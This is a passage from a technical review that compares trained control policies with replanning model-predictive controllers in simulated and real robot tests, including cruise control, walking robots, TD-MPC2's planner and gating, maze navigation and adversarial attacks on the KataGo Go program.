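This exceeds 1/9 only if $H$ is longer than about 2.3 seconds, and the penalty on jerk raises the threshold further. Below the threshold, the optimal plan is to do nothing. The benefit and the effort both grow in proportion to the acceleration, so if a small acceleration isn't worthwhile, a large one isn't either. With squared penalties, the planner would accelerate at least a little. At the next step the planner repeats the calculation and gets the same result, while the car in front pulls away by 5 metres every second.

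DDPG avoided this trap because its discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to costs roughly 100 steps, or 10 seconds, ahead. Simulating this run took 0.7 seconds with DDPG and 182 seconds with the 5-second planner, although a faster MPC implementation would presumably narrow the difference.

### Another car cuts in

Lin and colleagues next simulated another car cutting in, which suddenly left the gap 10 to 20 metres too short. The model was still exact. Over 75 such starts, DDPG's cost was 17.2% above the benchmark, and it was higher for shorter gaps. MPC again matched the benchmark.

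As with the pendulum, training may have reached states outside its starting range. Lin and colleagues mention that gap errors could exceed 15 metres while DDPG was exploring. But DDPG's replay buffer held only the latest 500,000 of the million training steps. By the second half of training, a competent policy would have braked early enough to keep the error above about −7 metres, even from the worst starting state. The cut-ins were therefore probably outside the distribution of the data that shaped the final policy.

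The result fits the theory well, but the policy's failure was mild. If the car had never restored the gap, its cost would have been many times the benchmark's, as it was for the short-horizon planner. The 17% figure therefore suggests that DDPG handled the cut-ins clumsily but usually restored the gap.

### Delays, a more realistic car and real traffic

The ranking changed when the planner's model was wrong. Lin and colleagues first delayed every command without updating that model or retraining DDPG. With delays of up to 0.2 seconds, typical of electric and hybrid cars, the two controllers had similar costs. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, typical of a truck with a combustion engine, MPC kept oscillating around the right gap and its cost was much higher, whereas DDPG settled.

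Lin and colleagues then replaced the simple model with a detailed simulation of a 2015 Toyota Prius that included a 0.2-second delay, switches between electric and hybrid driving, and a limit on engine power. When the car started at 15 m/s or less, the controllers performed about equally. At 25 m/s the car reached its power limit, MPC's command jumped, and its cost rose well above DDPG's. The jump disappeared when they removed the delay.

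In the last tests, the car in front followed three standard speed profiles that regulators use to measure fuel consumption and emissions. It sped up and braked, although both controllers had been designed for a car in front that kept a constant speed.

| Speed profile | MPC's cost compared with DDPG's | Gap error, DDPG (m) | Gap error, MPC (m) | Jerk, DDPG (m/s³) | Jerk, MPC (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
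| Highway | +52.2% | −0.9 to 0.7 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −2.8 to 2.2 | −13.7 to 9.9 |
| City | +7.5% | −1.3 to 7.4 | −0.8 to 1.4 | −6.8 to 13.7 | −24.0 to 20.8 |
| Aggressive | +22.2% | −2.2 to 27.2 | −1.2 to 21.8 | −22.6 to 11.1 | −31.3 to 19.3 |

DDPG had the lower cost in all three, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it copes better with large model errors. However, MPC kept the gap more accurately in every profile and never let the car get as far inside the safe distance as DDPG did. MPC's cost was higher because its ride was much jerkier, so the choice between them may depend on whether comfort or safety matters more.

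DDPG's advantage also didn't always grow with the model error. In the aggressive profile, the model error is large because the car in front accelerates and brakes harder than the controlled car can. Yet MPC's cost exceeded DDPG's by less than half as much there as on the highway.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the same wrong model hurt the planner more than DDPG because DDPG's theory allows for random changes of state, so the algorithm takes uncertainty into account. That explanation seems weak, because their training simulator had no such randomness. The only noise was the small amount that DDPG adds to its own actions for exploration.

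A likelier reason is that the policy reacted more gently. Suppose a controller removes a fraction $k$ of an error at every step, but each action arrives $d$ steps late:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-d}$$

With a delay of $d$ steps, the error dies out only if $k$ is below $2\cos\big(d\pi/(2d+1)\big)$. That limit is 0.62 for a delay of two steps and 0.35 for four. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a controller with $k = 0.5$ therefore settles when the delay is 0.2 seconds but oscillates more and more widely when it is 0.4 seconds. A controller with $k = 0.25$ settles in both cases. MPC's high jerk suggests that it was the more aggressive of the two controllers, as one might expect of a planner that treats its model as accurate and makes the fastest correction its objective function favors.

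If so, DDPG's tolerance was partly an accident of imperfect training. A heavier penalty on jerk, or a model that included the delay, could have given the planner the same tolerance. Earlier road tests had measured the delay of a Prius at 0.2 seconds, so this error was avoidable. The planner also had no estimator for the acceleration of the car in front. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a more robust form of MPC might do better, and in their summary they limit their conclusion to MPC without added robustness.

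### Random noise and local plans

Disturbances that average out to zero pose a different problem, because there is no constant error for an estimator to find. Researchers at Texas A&M University studied them with a method called decoupled data-based control (D2C). It first optimises a single sequence of actions from a fixed starting state, using the simulator to try out changes. It then adds a linear correction for departures from the planned path:

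$$a_t = \bar a_t + K_t\,(s_t - \bar s_t)$$

The bars mark the planned actions and states, and the matrices $K_t$ set the strength of the correction. Without replanning, D2C is a precomputed feedback rule like DDPG's actor rather than a form of MPC, but it is designed to work only near one path. It is also far smaller, optimising 30 planned torques for the pendulum, while DDPG's networks have 244,002 parameters.

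In *Decoupled Data Based Approach for Learning to Control Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2019) compared D2C with DDPG on a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and simulated swimmers with three and six links. They added random noise to the actions, up to the size of the largest planned action, and measured how far from the target each run ended. DDPG tolerated noise better in two of the four systems, apparently the swimmers, and D2C did as well or better in the other two. Beyond a certain noise level, D2C's errors suddenly became much more variable, because the noise had carried the system too far from the planned path for a linear correction to work.

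A year later, *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Parunandi and colleagues, 2020) reported a different ranking, with DDPG worse than D2C at every noise level. This version of D2C used a more efficient method to optimise the planned actions. Both papers give the same DDPG training times for all four systems, down to the hundredth of a second where they are that precise, so the DDPG policies were probably the same. The reversal therefore seems to come from better plans, which is a reason not to treat either result as a property of the two approaches.

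The 2020 study also added replanning. When the system strayed too far from its planned path, the program computed a new sequence from the current state, using the old sequence as the initial guess. Replanning performed best at all noise levels and removed D2C's weakness far from the path.

Wang and colleagues provide a theoretical reason to expect this. If ε is the size of the noise, the expected cost of a controller has the form

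$$J = J_0 + \varepsilon^2 J_1 + \varepsilon^4 J_2 + \dots$$

Wang and colleagues compare the optimal controller, which takes the noise into account, with one that acts optimally from every state as if there were no noise. They prove that the first two terms of the cost expansion, $J_0$ and $J_1$, are the same for both, so the costs differ only from the $\varepsilon^4$ term onwards. If the noise is small, halving it reduces the loss from ignoring it by a factor of about 16. A planner can therefore leave out small random noise with little loss, provided it keeps replanning. The proof assumes that the noise averages zero and is independent from one step to the next, so it doesn't apply to a steady wind or a delay.

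Replanning took so long that the experiment is a weaker test of practical controllers. One replan took about 0.5 seconds for the cart and pole, which needs a new action every 0.1 seconds. It took 25 seconds for a simulated fish and 90 seconds for the six-link swimmer, whose entire run lasts 9 seconds. The simulation waited for each new plan, and Wang and colleagues say that their replanning doesn't run in real time. They show how well a planner could do with unlimited computing time and the test simulator as its model.

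Their DDPG results also have weaknesses. For the fish, DDPG hadn't found a successful policy when training stopped, so its poor performance under noise has little to do with robustness. The same is true of a problem with 400 state variables, where the controller must steer a material into a striped pattern. When training was repeated with identical settings, DDPG produced policies that ended at noticeably different distances from the target, while D2C produced almost the same result each time.

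Wang and colleagues also tried the usual remedy for learned policies by training DDPG with various levels of noise on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks. A policy trained at a given noise level did no better at that level than policies trained at other levels. When the noise affected the states as well as the actions, even small amounts led to bad policies. Adding noise isn't enough by itself, though these results don't show that the remedy fails in general, since DDPG is known for unstable training.

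Replanning doesn't always outperform a learned policy when conditions change at random. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Julian and Kochenderfer, who simulated a team of drones monitoring a wildfire that spread randomly. A learned policy, whose input included images of the fire, collected moderately more reward than a receding-horizon planner. This planning problem is much harder than balancing a pole on a cart.

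### Pushes against a walking robot

Planning is harder for a walking robot because its feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground. In *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, Akki and Chen (2025) simulated the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, walking in a straight line at 0.5 metres per second. They trained a policy for a million steps with PPO, the algorithm that kept balancing a pole when DDPG failed in the tests by Abdullah and colleagues. Lin and colleagues used the same number of steps for a car with three state variables.

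The planner used *predictive sampling*, which at each step generates random variations on a plan, simulates them all and keeps the best. It did this in MuJoCo, the physics program that also ran the test, so it had a nearly perfect model of the robot.

Akki and Chen pushed the walking robot at its centre of mass with 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds. After a forward push, the robot deviated by 0.4 metres under the policy and 0.65 metres under the planner. The policy also brought the speed back to normal about a quarter of a second sooner. It responded mainly with the joints that swing the legs forwards and backwards, while the planner spread the effort over all three joints of each leg.

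The planner recovered better from larger pushes. The policy used less energy but had difficulty on terrain that wasn't in its training. Akki and Chen attribute this difficulty to the policy's dependence on the environment it learned in.

The planner had the exact model but did not outperform the policy after moderate pushes, probably because random sampling rarely finds the best plan for twelve joints. The planner's walk was unsteady even before the push, with a variance in sideways speed of 0.056, compared with 0.0012 for the policy. A large push can put the robot into a posture that never occurred in training, where a rough plan based on correct physics may work better than a well-trained reaction learned in other postures.

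The terrain test probably favoured the planner, which forecasts with the test simulator and so presumably had the new ground in its model. A real robot would first have to measure the ground with cameras or its feet. Akki and Chen matched the controllers' walking speeds, but the two may still have pursued different objectives. A policy whose reward puts more weight on steady walking will recover more smoothly for that reason alone.

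### Does the accuracy of the model explain the disagreements?

The table sorts the results by what was unforeseen. "Exact" means that the planner's model matched the test apart from any noise or push.

| Unforeseen condition | Study | Planner's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ernst and colleagues | Exact except for coarser time steps | MPC slightly cheaper, but its solver sometimes failed |
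| Nothing | Lin and colleagues | Exact | DDPG 5.8% above the benchmark, MPC level with it |
| Starting state | Lin and colleagues | Exact | DDPG 17.2% above the benchmark, MPC level with it |
| Random noise, no replanning | Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Exact | DDPG better in two of four systems |
| Random noise | Wang and colleagues, 2020 | Exact | Replanning best and DDPG worst, but not in real time |
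| Moderate push | Akki and Chen | Exact | Policy recovered faster |
| Large push | Akki and Chen | Exact | MPC recovered better |
| New terrain | Akki and Chen | Presumably exact | Policy had difficulty |
| Joint friction, no adaptation | Koryakovskiy and colleagues | Wrong | MPC cheaper at first, policy cheaper from µ = 0.09, but policy broke the limits sooner |
| Joint friction, with adaptation | Koryakovskiy and colleagues | Corrected during the run | Idealised MPC best throughout |
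| Delay of up to 0.2 seconds | Lin and colleagues | Wrong | Similar |
| Delay of 0.4 seconds | Lin and colleagues | Wrong | DDPG much cheaper |
| Realistic car in traffic | Lin and colleagues | Wrong | MPC 7.5% to 52.2% more expensive, but closer to the right gap |

Which method did better depended largely on the accuracy of the planner's model. With an exact model, replanning was usually at least as good as the learned policy, and its advantage was clearest for unfamiliar starting states. The learned policies compared best against planners whose model was wrong and never corrected. The cleanest evidence comes from Koryakovskiy and colleagues, who tested a planner with and without a friction estimator on the same task and at the same friction levels. The planner's regret grew with friction when it had no estimator, but hardly changed when it had one.

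However, accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the policies in the friction and cruise-control experiments had trained on the same wrong models that the planners used. Perfect training and perfect planning would have produced nearly the same control law and nearly the same losses, so the differences must come from imperfections in each. DDPG's imperfections seem to have made its control gentler in the cruise-control task, which helped when there was a delay. On the cart, the learned policy reached the position limits sooner than the planner did. So there is little reason to expect that a policy trained on a wrong model will generally tolerate that model's errors better than a planner that uses it.

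The quality of the planner also matters. The largest difference in any of these studies came from shortening the cruise controller's horizon from 2.8 to 2.7 seconds, not from unforeseen conditions. This made the controller's cost more than 14 times higher, even with an exact model. Ernst and colleagues' solver failures and the unsteady walk of Akki and Chen's robot were also problems with the planning, not the equations. A comparison that uses only one horizon and one solver can therefore make MPC look much better or worse than it is, just as a single training run can for DDPG.

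An experiment to separate these causes would train several policies at each of several levels of model error, give planners the same models, and vary the horizon and the solver independently. It would also give the policies and planners the same information about the change, for example by adding recent history to the policy's input and an estimator to the planner. None of the studies in the table does all of this.

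These simulations also leave out some of the conditions in which the two methods should differ most. None changed the goal or the limits after training. None corrupted the measurements either, so the ten runs by Hao and Han remain the only direct comparison here under faulty sensors.

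## Experiments with the same training, with and without planning at run time

The simulations in the last section compared complete controllers, so differences in tuning, solvers or training runs could explain the results. A cleaner design is to train one agent with both a policy and a planner, freeze its weights, and run the same tests with the planner on and off. The two conditions then differ only in whether the agent searches at run time.

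### TD-MPC2

Most experiments of this kind use TD-MPC2, the system with a learned world model described earlier, which Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2024. Its *encoder* compresses the state into 512 numbers, $z$, and its planner draws on a policy π and five critics. At each step, the planner does the following:

1. It assembles 512 candidate sequences of three actions each. It gets 24 of them by running the policy inside the world model, and draws the rest at random around its current best guess.
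2. It scores every candidate by
$$J = R(z_0,a_0) + \gamma R(z_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(z_2,a_2) + \gamma^3 Q(z_3,\pi(z_3))$$
where $R$ is the predicted reward and $Q$ the critics' estimate.
3. It averages the best 64 candidates, giving the better ones more weight, and draws again around the result. It does this six times.
4. It applies the first action and keeps the rest as the starting guess for the next step.

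Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, put the cost at 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 evaluations of the world model per step.

The planner plans only a short way ahead. In the DMControl tasks described below, each action lasts for two simulator steps, so a plan covers six of the 1,000 steps in a run. Later rewards affect the plan only through the critics' estimates. The planner therefore makes short-range improvements to behavior that the policy and critics largely determine.

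### Five disturbances at once

Goh and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 agents on 103 simulated tasks, three times per task, and tested 102 of the tasks under disturbances. The tested tasks come from four collections: 39 from DMControl (swinging, balancing, reaching and running), 50 from Meta-World (a robot arm), 10 from MyoSuite (a muscle-driven hand) and three from ManiSkill2. A simulator bug ruled out a fourth ManiSkill2 task.

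Besides the planner and the agent's own policy, the study included an *imitator*, a small network trained on 500 undisturbed runs per agent to copy the planner's actions.

In the disturbed runs, five things went wrong together:

- Every measurement contained random noise of about 0.5% of its usual variation.
- Every action contained noise of 0.005, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- One or two sudden kicks per run changed the machine's velocities.
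- Gravity was up to 5% too strong or too weak for the whole run.
- A random force acted on the machine in about 15% of steps.

Nobody retrained the networks or gave them any information about the changes, so the planner's world model still described the undisturbed machine.

| Tasks | Planner | Agent's own policy | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl, return out of 1,000 | 820 → 616 | 560 → 390 | 623 → 405 |
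| Meta-World, success rate | 84% → 51% | 82% → 49% | 87% → 47% |
| MyoSuite, success rate | 40% → 40% | 18% → 17% | 35% → 32% |

On DMControl, the planner outscored the agent's own policy by 260 points without disturbances and by 226 with them. Under disturbances, the planner lost more points than the policy (204 against 170) but a smaller share of its return (25% against 30%), so whether planning reduced the damage depends on whether it is measured in points or percentages. The imitator lost more than either on both measures (218 points, or 35%).

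Goh and colleagues also list results for each task, but only for the planner and the imitator. Nine of the 39 tasks accounted for about 80% of the planner's total loss: four with a pole on a cart, four in which a small arm reaches for a target, and one with a swimming fish. Replanning barely helped on these nine, where the planner's average fell from 806 to 102 and the imitator's from 777 to 91. The random force had the same limit in every task, so it may have been too strong for the machines with the weakest motors.

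On the other 30 tasks, the planner's average fell 6.5%, from 824 to 770, and the imitator's fell 13%, from 577 to 499. This suggests that planning reduces the loss when the machine remains controllable, though I chose this split after seeing the results, so it deserves some caution. But the planner was already 247 points ahead before the disturbances, which added only 24 points to its lead.

On Meta-World, the three controllers ended within four points of each other, and the planner and the policy each lost 33 points. On the three ManiSkill2 tasks that appear in both tests, the planner fell from 78% to 66%. Its reported average rose from 65% to 66% only because the first figure includes a difficult fourth task. The agent's own policy ended at 63% and can't have started above about 65%, so it lost very little, although three tasks are too few to conclude much.

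The uncertainty is large throughout. On DMControl, the 95% intervals for the disturbed returns are about ±100 points. Much of that comes from differences between tasks, so comparing the planner with the agent's own policy task by task would be more precise, but Goh and colleagues don't provide that comparison.

Results also depend on luck in training. On DMControl's pendulum swing-up task, the planner averaged 570 without disturbances, with an interval of ±1,227, which is consistent with two agents scoring about 855 and one scoring zero. Under disturbances, the imitator averaged 441 and the planner 394, but with one failed agent in three, that difference is not evidence that either method is better.

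All five disturbances acted together, so the experiment also doesn't separate a planner's response to a kick from its response to altered gravity. In theory, replanning should help much more with the kick.

The planner took 27 milliseconds per step on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, compared with 2 for the policy. Cutting the number of candidates from 512 to 64 saved less than half a millisecond, because most of the time goes to fixed overheads, and it lowered the return without disturbances from 820 to 639. Simulated time normally stops while a controller computes, so these returns probably include no penalty for slow planning.

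### A policy trained to assist a planner

Switching off TD-MPC2's planner isn't quite a fair test of policies in general. During training, the planner chooses the actions that fill the replay buffer, so the policy learns from states that the planner reaches. When the policy acts alone, its errors take it to other states. DDPG's actor, by contrast, trains on the states that its own mistakes lead to. TD-MPC2's policy also has an easier task during training, since it only has to suggest a few good candidates and the planner can reject bad ones.

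Policies trained to act alone do better than TD-MPC2's own policy. Goh and colleagues quote earlier results for DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a world model, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses no world model. On undisturbed DMControl tasks, DreamerV3 scored 735 and SAC scored 631, against 560 for TD-MPC2's policy. On Meta-World, SAC succeeded in 84% of runs, the same as the planner. The disturbance test included neither method, so it does not show how a good stand-alone policy would have compared.

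In a second comparison, Spieler and Behnke ran TD-MPC2 with and without its planner, under ordinary conditions and on a smaller selection of tasks. It averaged 657 on DMControl with the planner and 367 with the policy alone. On Meta-World, success fell from 67% to 38% without the planner, whereas Goh and colleagues found a difference of only two points there. The two groups used different sets of tasks, so the benefit of planning seems to vary greatly from task to task.

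The benefit of planning at run time also depends on how the policy learned. Spieler and Behnke tested BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitating the planner throughout training. On six DMControl tasks with camera images as input, BMPC averaged 504 with its planner and 487 without it. The policy alone scored slightly higher on two of the six tasks. Most of the planner's advantage disappeared, apparently because the policy had learned to do what the planner does.

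Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, starts from five action sequences that the policy proposes and improves each one by following the gradient of its predicted return. This takes 15 evaluations of the world model per step instead of 9,216. Added to BMPC's policy, it raised the score of a running humanoid from 458 to 531 and doubled the score on a reaching task. But on a task in which a robot arm presses a button, the policy alone succeeded every time, while the planner succeeded in 67% of runs. When they removed the planner's penalty for disagreement among the critics, it also succeeded every time, but they trained only three agents per method, so the difference could be due to chance.

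The planner's lead in ordinary conditions therefore depends partly on how good the policy is. An experiment that isolates the benefit of planning under unforeseen conditions would start with a policy, such as BMPC's, that matches the planner in familiar conditions and then add disturbances, but neither group did this.

### Planning only in unfamiliar states

If planning mainly helps when something unusual happens, a controller could save time by planning only then. Goh and colleagues built their imitator for this purpose. In their combined controller, Fast-TD-MPC, the imitator acts in familiar states and a *gate* calls the planner in unfamiliar ones. The gate computes

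$$g(z) = (z-\bar z)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average encoded state over 400 of the imitator's own undisturbed runs and Σ describes how those states vary. This is a squared distance from the average, in which a deviation counts for more if familiar states rarely vary in that direction. If $g$ exceeds a threshold, the planner takes over for that step. The calculation takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

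Goh and colleagues set the threshold at various percentiles of the distances in another 100 undisturbed runs. The table shows the DMControl results, with the undisturbed figure first in each cell.

| Controller | Steps with planning | Return | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner always | 100% → 100% | 820 → 616 | 27.3 → 27.2 |
| Gate at the median | 68% → 88% | 829 → 617 | 19.4 → 24.5 |
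| Gate at the 90th percentile | 18% → 45% | 785 → 586 | 6.5 → 13.6 |
| Gate at the 99th percentile | 1% → 16% | 650 → 439 | 1.9 → 5.6 |
| Planner on every other step | 50% → 50% | 813 → 577 | 14.4 → 14.5 |
| Imitator always | 0% → 0% | 623 → 405 | 1.6 → 1.7 |

With the gate's threshold set at the 90th percentile, the controller planned on 18% of undisturbed steps and closed about four fifths of the gap between the imitator and the full planner. Under disturbances, it planned more than twice as often and again closed most of the gap. In one run with a two-legged walker, a kick at step 312 pushed the distance over the threshold, and the planner took over for several steps before the imitator resumed.

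Under disturbances, the gate did only slightly better than planning on every other step, which took about the same time, and the nine-point difference is much smaller than the intervals. The gate's main advantage is saving time when nothing is wrong. On Meta-World, it could add little because the imitator alone already matched the planner. On MyoSuite, a fixed schedule was better. Planning on every tenth step matched the full planner's 40% success rate at 6.6 milliseconds per step, while the gate at the 90th percentile planned on 60% of steps and reached 37%.

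Switching to the planner in states unfamiliar to the imitator probably works because the planner's world model learned from a wider range of data. The imitator learned only from a finished planner's runs, while the world model trained on everything TD-MPC2 did while learning, including its clumsy early attempts. In a state that is new to both, the planner may do no better than the imitator.

The gate also uses only the current state. It can detect a kick because the kick puts the machine in an unusual posture. If gravity is slightly stronger, the posture still looks ordinary at first, so the gate won't react until the machine has drifted into an unusual state. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the gate detects trouble only after the machine is already in trouble.

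### Deciding when to replan

Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal that a machine has changed, even when its posture is familiar. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such a comparison to decide when to replan. Between replans, its controller carries out the rest of the last plan without correcting it.

How long a controller can safely follow an old plan depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose the model of the one-number system, in which deviations grow by half at every step, is wrong by 0.01 per step. A controller that follows an old plan is off by 0.01 after one step, 0.13 after five and 1.13 after ten. Cheng and colleagues prove bounds on the extra cost of reusing plans, compared with a controller with perfect foresight. For a fixed number of steps between plans, the bound contains the square of the factor by which errors can grow over those steps, and this factor can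 increase exponentially with the number of steps in a system that amplifies errors.

AdaReP therefore has no fixed schedule. It measures the distance $d$ between the predicted and the actual state, and replans when $d$ exceeds a tolerance

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0\, e^{-\alpha\, \bar d}\, e^{-\beta\, \bar L}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the recent average of $d$, $\bar L$ estimates how sensitive the machine currently is, and $\varepsilon_0$, α and β are constant settings. The tolerance shrinks when predictions have been poor or when small errors would have large effects. For example, when a robot opens a door by pushing near the hinge, a small hand movement turns the door a long way, so AdaReP replans more often.

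The sensitivity estimate is crude because it divides the latest change in state by the size of the action. A pendulum swinging freely with its motor almost off would therefore seem extremely sensitive. The proof for the adaptive rule assumes that the estimates never fall too far below the true values, which nobody can check while the machine runs.

On 30 DMControl tasks, AdaReP cut the world-model evaluations made by TD-MPC2's planner by 54.5% while keeping nearly the same average score. If the planner kept its usual horizon of three actions, it had to replan at least every three steps, so the largest possible reduction was two thirds. Much of TD-MPC2's replanning therefore seems unnecessary in ordinary conditions.

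Cheng and colleagues also tested AdaReP on a real robot arm that opened doors and moved a T-shaped block. The arm succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts with AdaReP and in 34 of 50 when it replanned at every step. AdaReP needed over 80% fewer model evaluations. The researchers describe the success rates as comparable, and 50 attempts are too few to show that a difference this small is real.

As increasing noise was added to the state in simulation, AdaReP replanned more often, and its success rate stayed level with that of replanning at every step. But every new plan still uses the same model, so AdaReP can at best roughly match constant replanning. The comparison that triggers replanning could instead trigger an update to the model, as the friction estimator of Koryakovskiy and colleagues did for the pendulum on a cart.

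### Policies and planners trained on the same recordings

The disturbances so far left each task basically the same. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested larger changes, including new surroundings and a new goal. They compared a planner with five policy-learning methods, rather than switching a planner on and off within one agent. All six methods used the same recordings of states and actions, without rewards, so none could gain an advantage by collecting better data.

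Their planner, PLDM, learns an encoder and a model that predicts the next encoded state. To reach a goal, it searches for actions whose predicted states come close to the encoded goal, and normally replans at every step. Four of the other methods learn policies that take a goal as an extra input. The fifth, HILP, learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. It also learns a policy that can move in any direction within that representation.

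In the first task, a dot has to get from one room to another through a door. All methods saw the rooms from above, as an image. With three million recorded transitions of good quality, the planner came last:

| Method | Success with good recordings | Success when no recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
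| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM (planner) | 80% | 34% |

Sobal and colleagues suggest that the planner gained less from good recordings because it learns only how the dot moves, not which movements were skilful. This helped when the data were poor, because random movements are enough to learn the dynamics. Random movements rarely travel far, so a policy trained on them has few examples of reaching distant goals. The planner also did best with little data, succeeding almost half the time when trained on only a few thousand transitions.

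The second column tests whether a method can join partial paths into a complete one. In its conference abstract, *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* describes the planner as comparable to the leading policy methods at this. That is generous for this test, in which HILP succeeded in every run and the planner in about a third.

In the next test, the dot had to avoid a pursuer, although every method had been trained only to reach places. Sobal and colleagues adapted the planner simply by reversing the sign of its cost, so that it looked for states far from the pursuer. HILP could reverse its direction of movement in a similar way, but it escaped less often. The other four methods could not represent the task. This is the clearest experimental support so far for the planner's advantage when a goal changes.

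In the last test, the methods learned from random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 maze layouts and then had to navigate new ones. All of them could reach 100% success on a single fixed maze. In new mazes, only the planner succeeded reliably, and it did best even after training on only five layouts. The policies did worse as the new mazes became less like the training mazes, while the planner continued to perform well.

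The new walls were visible in the image, so every method received the information it needed. The likely explanation is that the planner had less to generalise. Its model predicts what happens in the next moment, for example that a wall stops the dot, and this works the same way in every maze. A policy has to choose a direction from the whole layout, because the right direction at one spot can depend on a wall at the far end of the maze.

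This is stronger evidence for planning than the DMControl results, but its scope is narrower. The methods were trained on the same data but used separate networks, so part of the gap may come from differences in what the networks learned to represent. Both tasks involve moving a point through a flat space, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to physical robots. Evaluation with the planner was also about 100 times slower. A visible wall is an easier unforeseen condition to handle than a worn bearing, which would not appear in a camera image.

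### Go programs: an exact model and a wrong value estimate

The rules of Go give programs a perfect prediction model, whereas the maze planner's model had to be learned. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, searches a tree of possible moves before it plays. It can't follow most lines to the end of the game, so a neural network estimates who is winning where each line stops. This estimate serves the same purpose as TD-MPC2's critics at the end of a three-step plan. KataGo can also play without the search, using only its policy network, so it provides another comparison of the same training with and without planning.

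In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, far more than is practical, it lost about 72% of games.

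The opponent doesn't play well in general, but it lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. A deeper search doesn't help much, because most of its lines stop before the capture and end in the same wrong estimate. An earlier attack by the same group tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. That attack worked much less well once KataGo searched, because search can correct an error whose consequences appear within the lines it explores.

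Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The first was extra training that KataGo's developers had given it on positions with such rings. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third replaced its network with one of a different type. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, respectively. Most of the new attacks were also variations on the ring.

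KataGo's opponent searched for its weaknesses, so a robot disturbed only by wind and friction should encounter such errors far less often. But the experiment separates errors in the learned value estimate from errors in the model, which robot tests usually mix. KataGo had an exact model and made a new plan for every move, and it still lost in unfamiliar positions because its value estimate was wrong there. The pendulum planner that looks only a few steps ahead has the same weakness if its terminal cost comes from a critic that was never trained on fast spins.

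## Tests on real machines

In the simulations, the ranking of trained policies and planners depended largely on whether the planner's model matched the system. On a real machine no model matches exactly, because gears wear, batteries run down and soft ground gives way. That should favour trained policies, at least against planners that never correct their models. Trained policies won two well-known comparisons, with a walking robot and a racing drone, but a planner beat the trained policy in two more recent tests.

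### Walking on mud, snow and rubble

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The policy was blind, meaning it received measurements from the joints and a motion sensor but no camera images. The training simulator contained only rigid hills, steps and stairs.

Training had two stages. A *teacher* policy first learned by trial and error, using information that the real robot can't measure, such as the exact shape of the ground and the friction under each foot. A *student* policy then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from the last two seconds of the robot's own measurements. The student ran on the real robot without further training.

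The two-second history gives this policy a memory, which the original DDPG actor lacks. When a foot hit a step, the policy lifted that foot higher on the next swing, a reflex that nobody had programmed. The left front foot rose as high as 22.5 centimetres, compared with 12.9 on flat ground. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate network that could reconstruct, from the policy's internal activity, the shape of the ground and which feet were touching it.

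The researchers compared the policy with an earlier model-based controller for the same robot, which optimised the robot's motion as it walked. In a forest, this controller often failed on loose branches, thick vegetation and mud, while the policy never did. The policy was also faster, at 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, compared with 0.20 on both for the model-based controller. These speeds overstate the model-based controller's performance because they leave out its falls, after which a person set the robot back in a more stable position.

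Lee and colleagues tested the robot indoors on steps of several heights, with ten attempts at each height. They repeated the test with a 10-kilogram payload, 22.7% of the robot's weight, which the simulator had never included. With the payload, the policy could still climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the model-based controller couldn't climb any. An engineer who knew about the payload could have entered its mass into the model, but presumably nobody did, since the researchers treated it as a mismatch.

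A team called CERBERUS later used the policy in conditions closer to real service, at the Urban Circuit of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The policy replaced the team's model-based controller and drove two robots in four 60-minute missions, in which people could steer the robots remotely but not touch them. Lee and colleagues, who developed the policy, report no failures. Accounts from companies or agencies that routinely operate such robots would be more informative, but they seem to be rare.

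In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues gave the ANYmal robot a map of the ground from cameras or laser sensors. They report no falls in any outdoor, underground or urban deployment. The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes, about as long as a hiking guide suggests for people. It stopped only for a battery change and a detached shoe.

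These deployments also provide some of the best evidence on corrupted measurements. A reflective metal floor appeared in the map as a trench, snow left the map empty, and overhanging branches looked like tall obstacles. The robot kept walking because its policy could fall back on measurements from its legs. The pendulum with a biased angle sensor had no such second source of information. But the faults weren't wholly unforeseen, since Miki and colleagues had trained the policy on maps with noise, bias and gaps.

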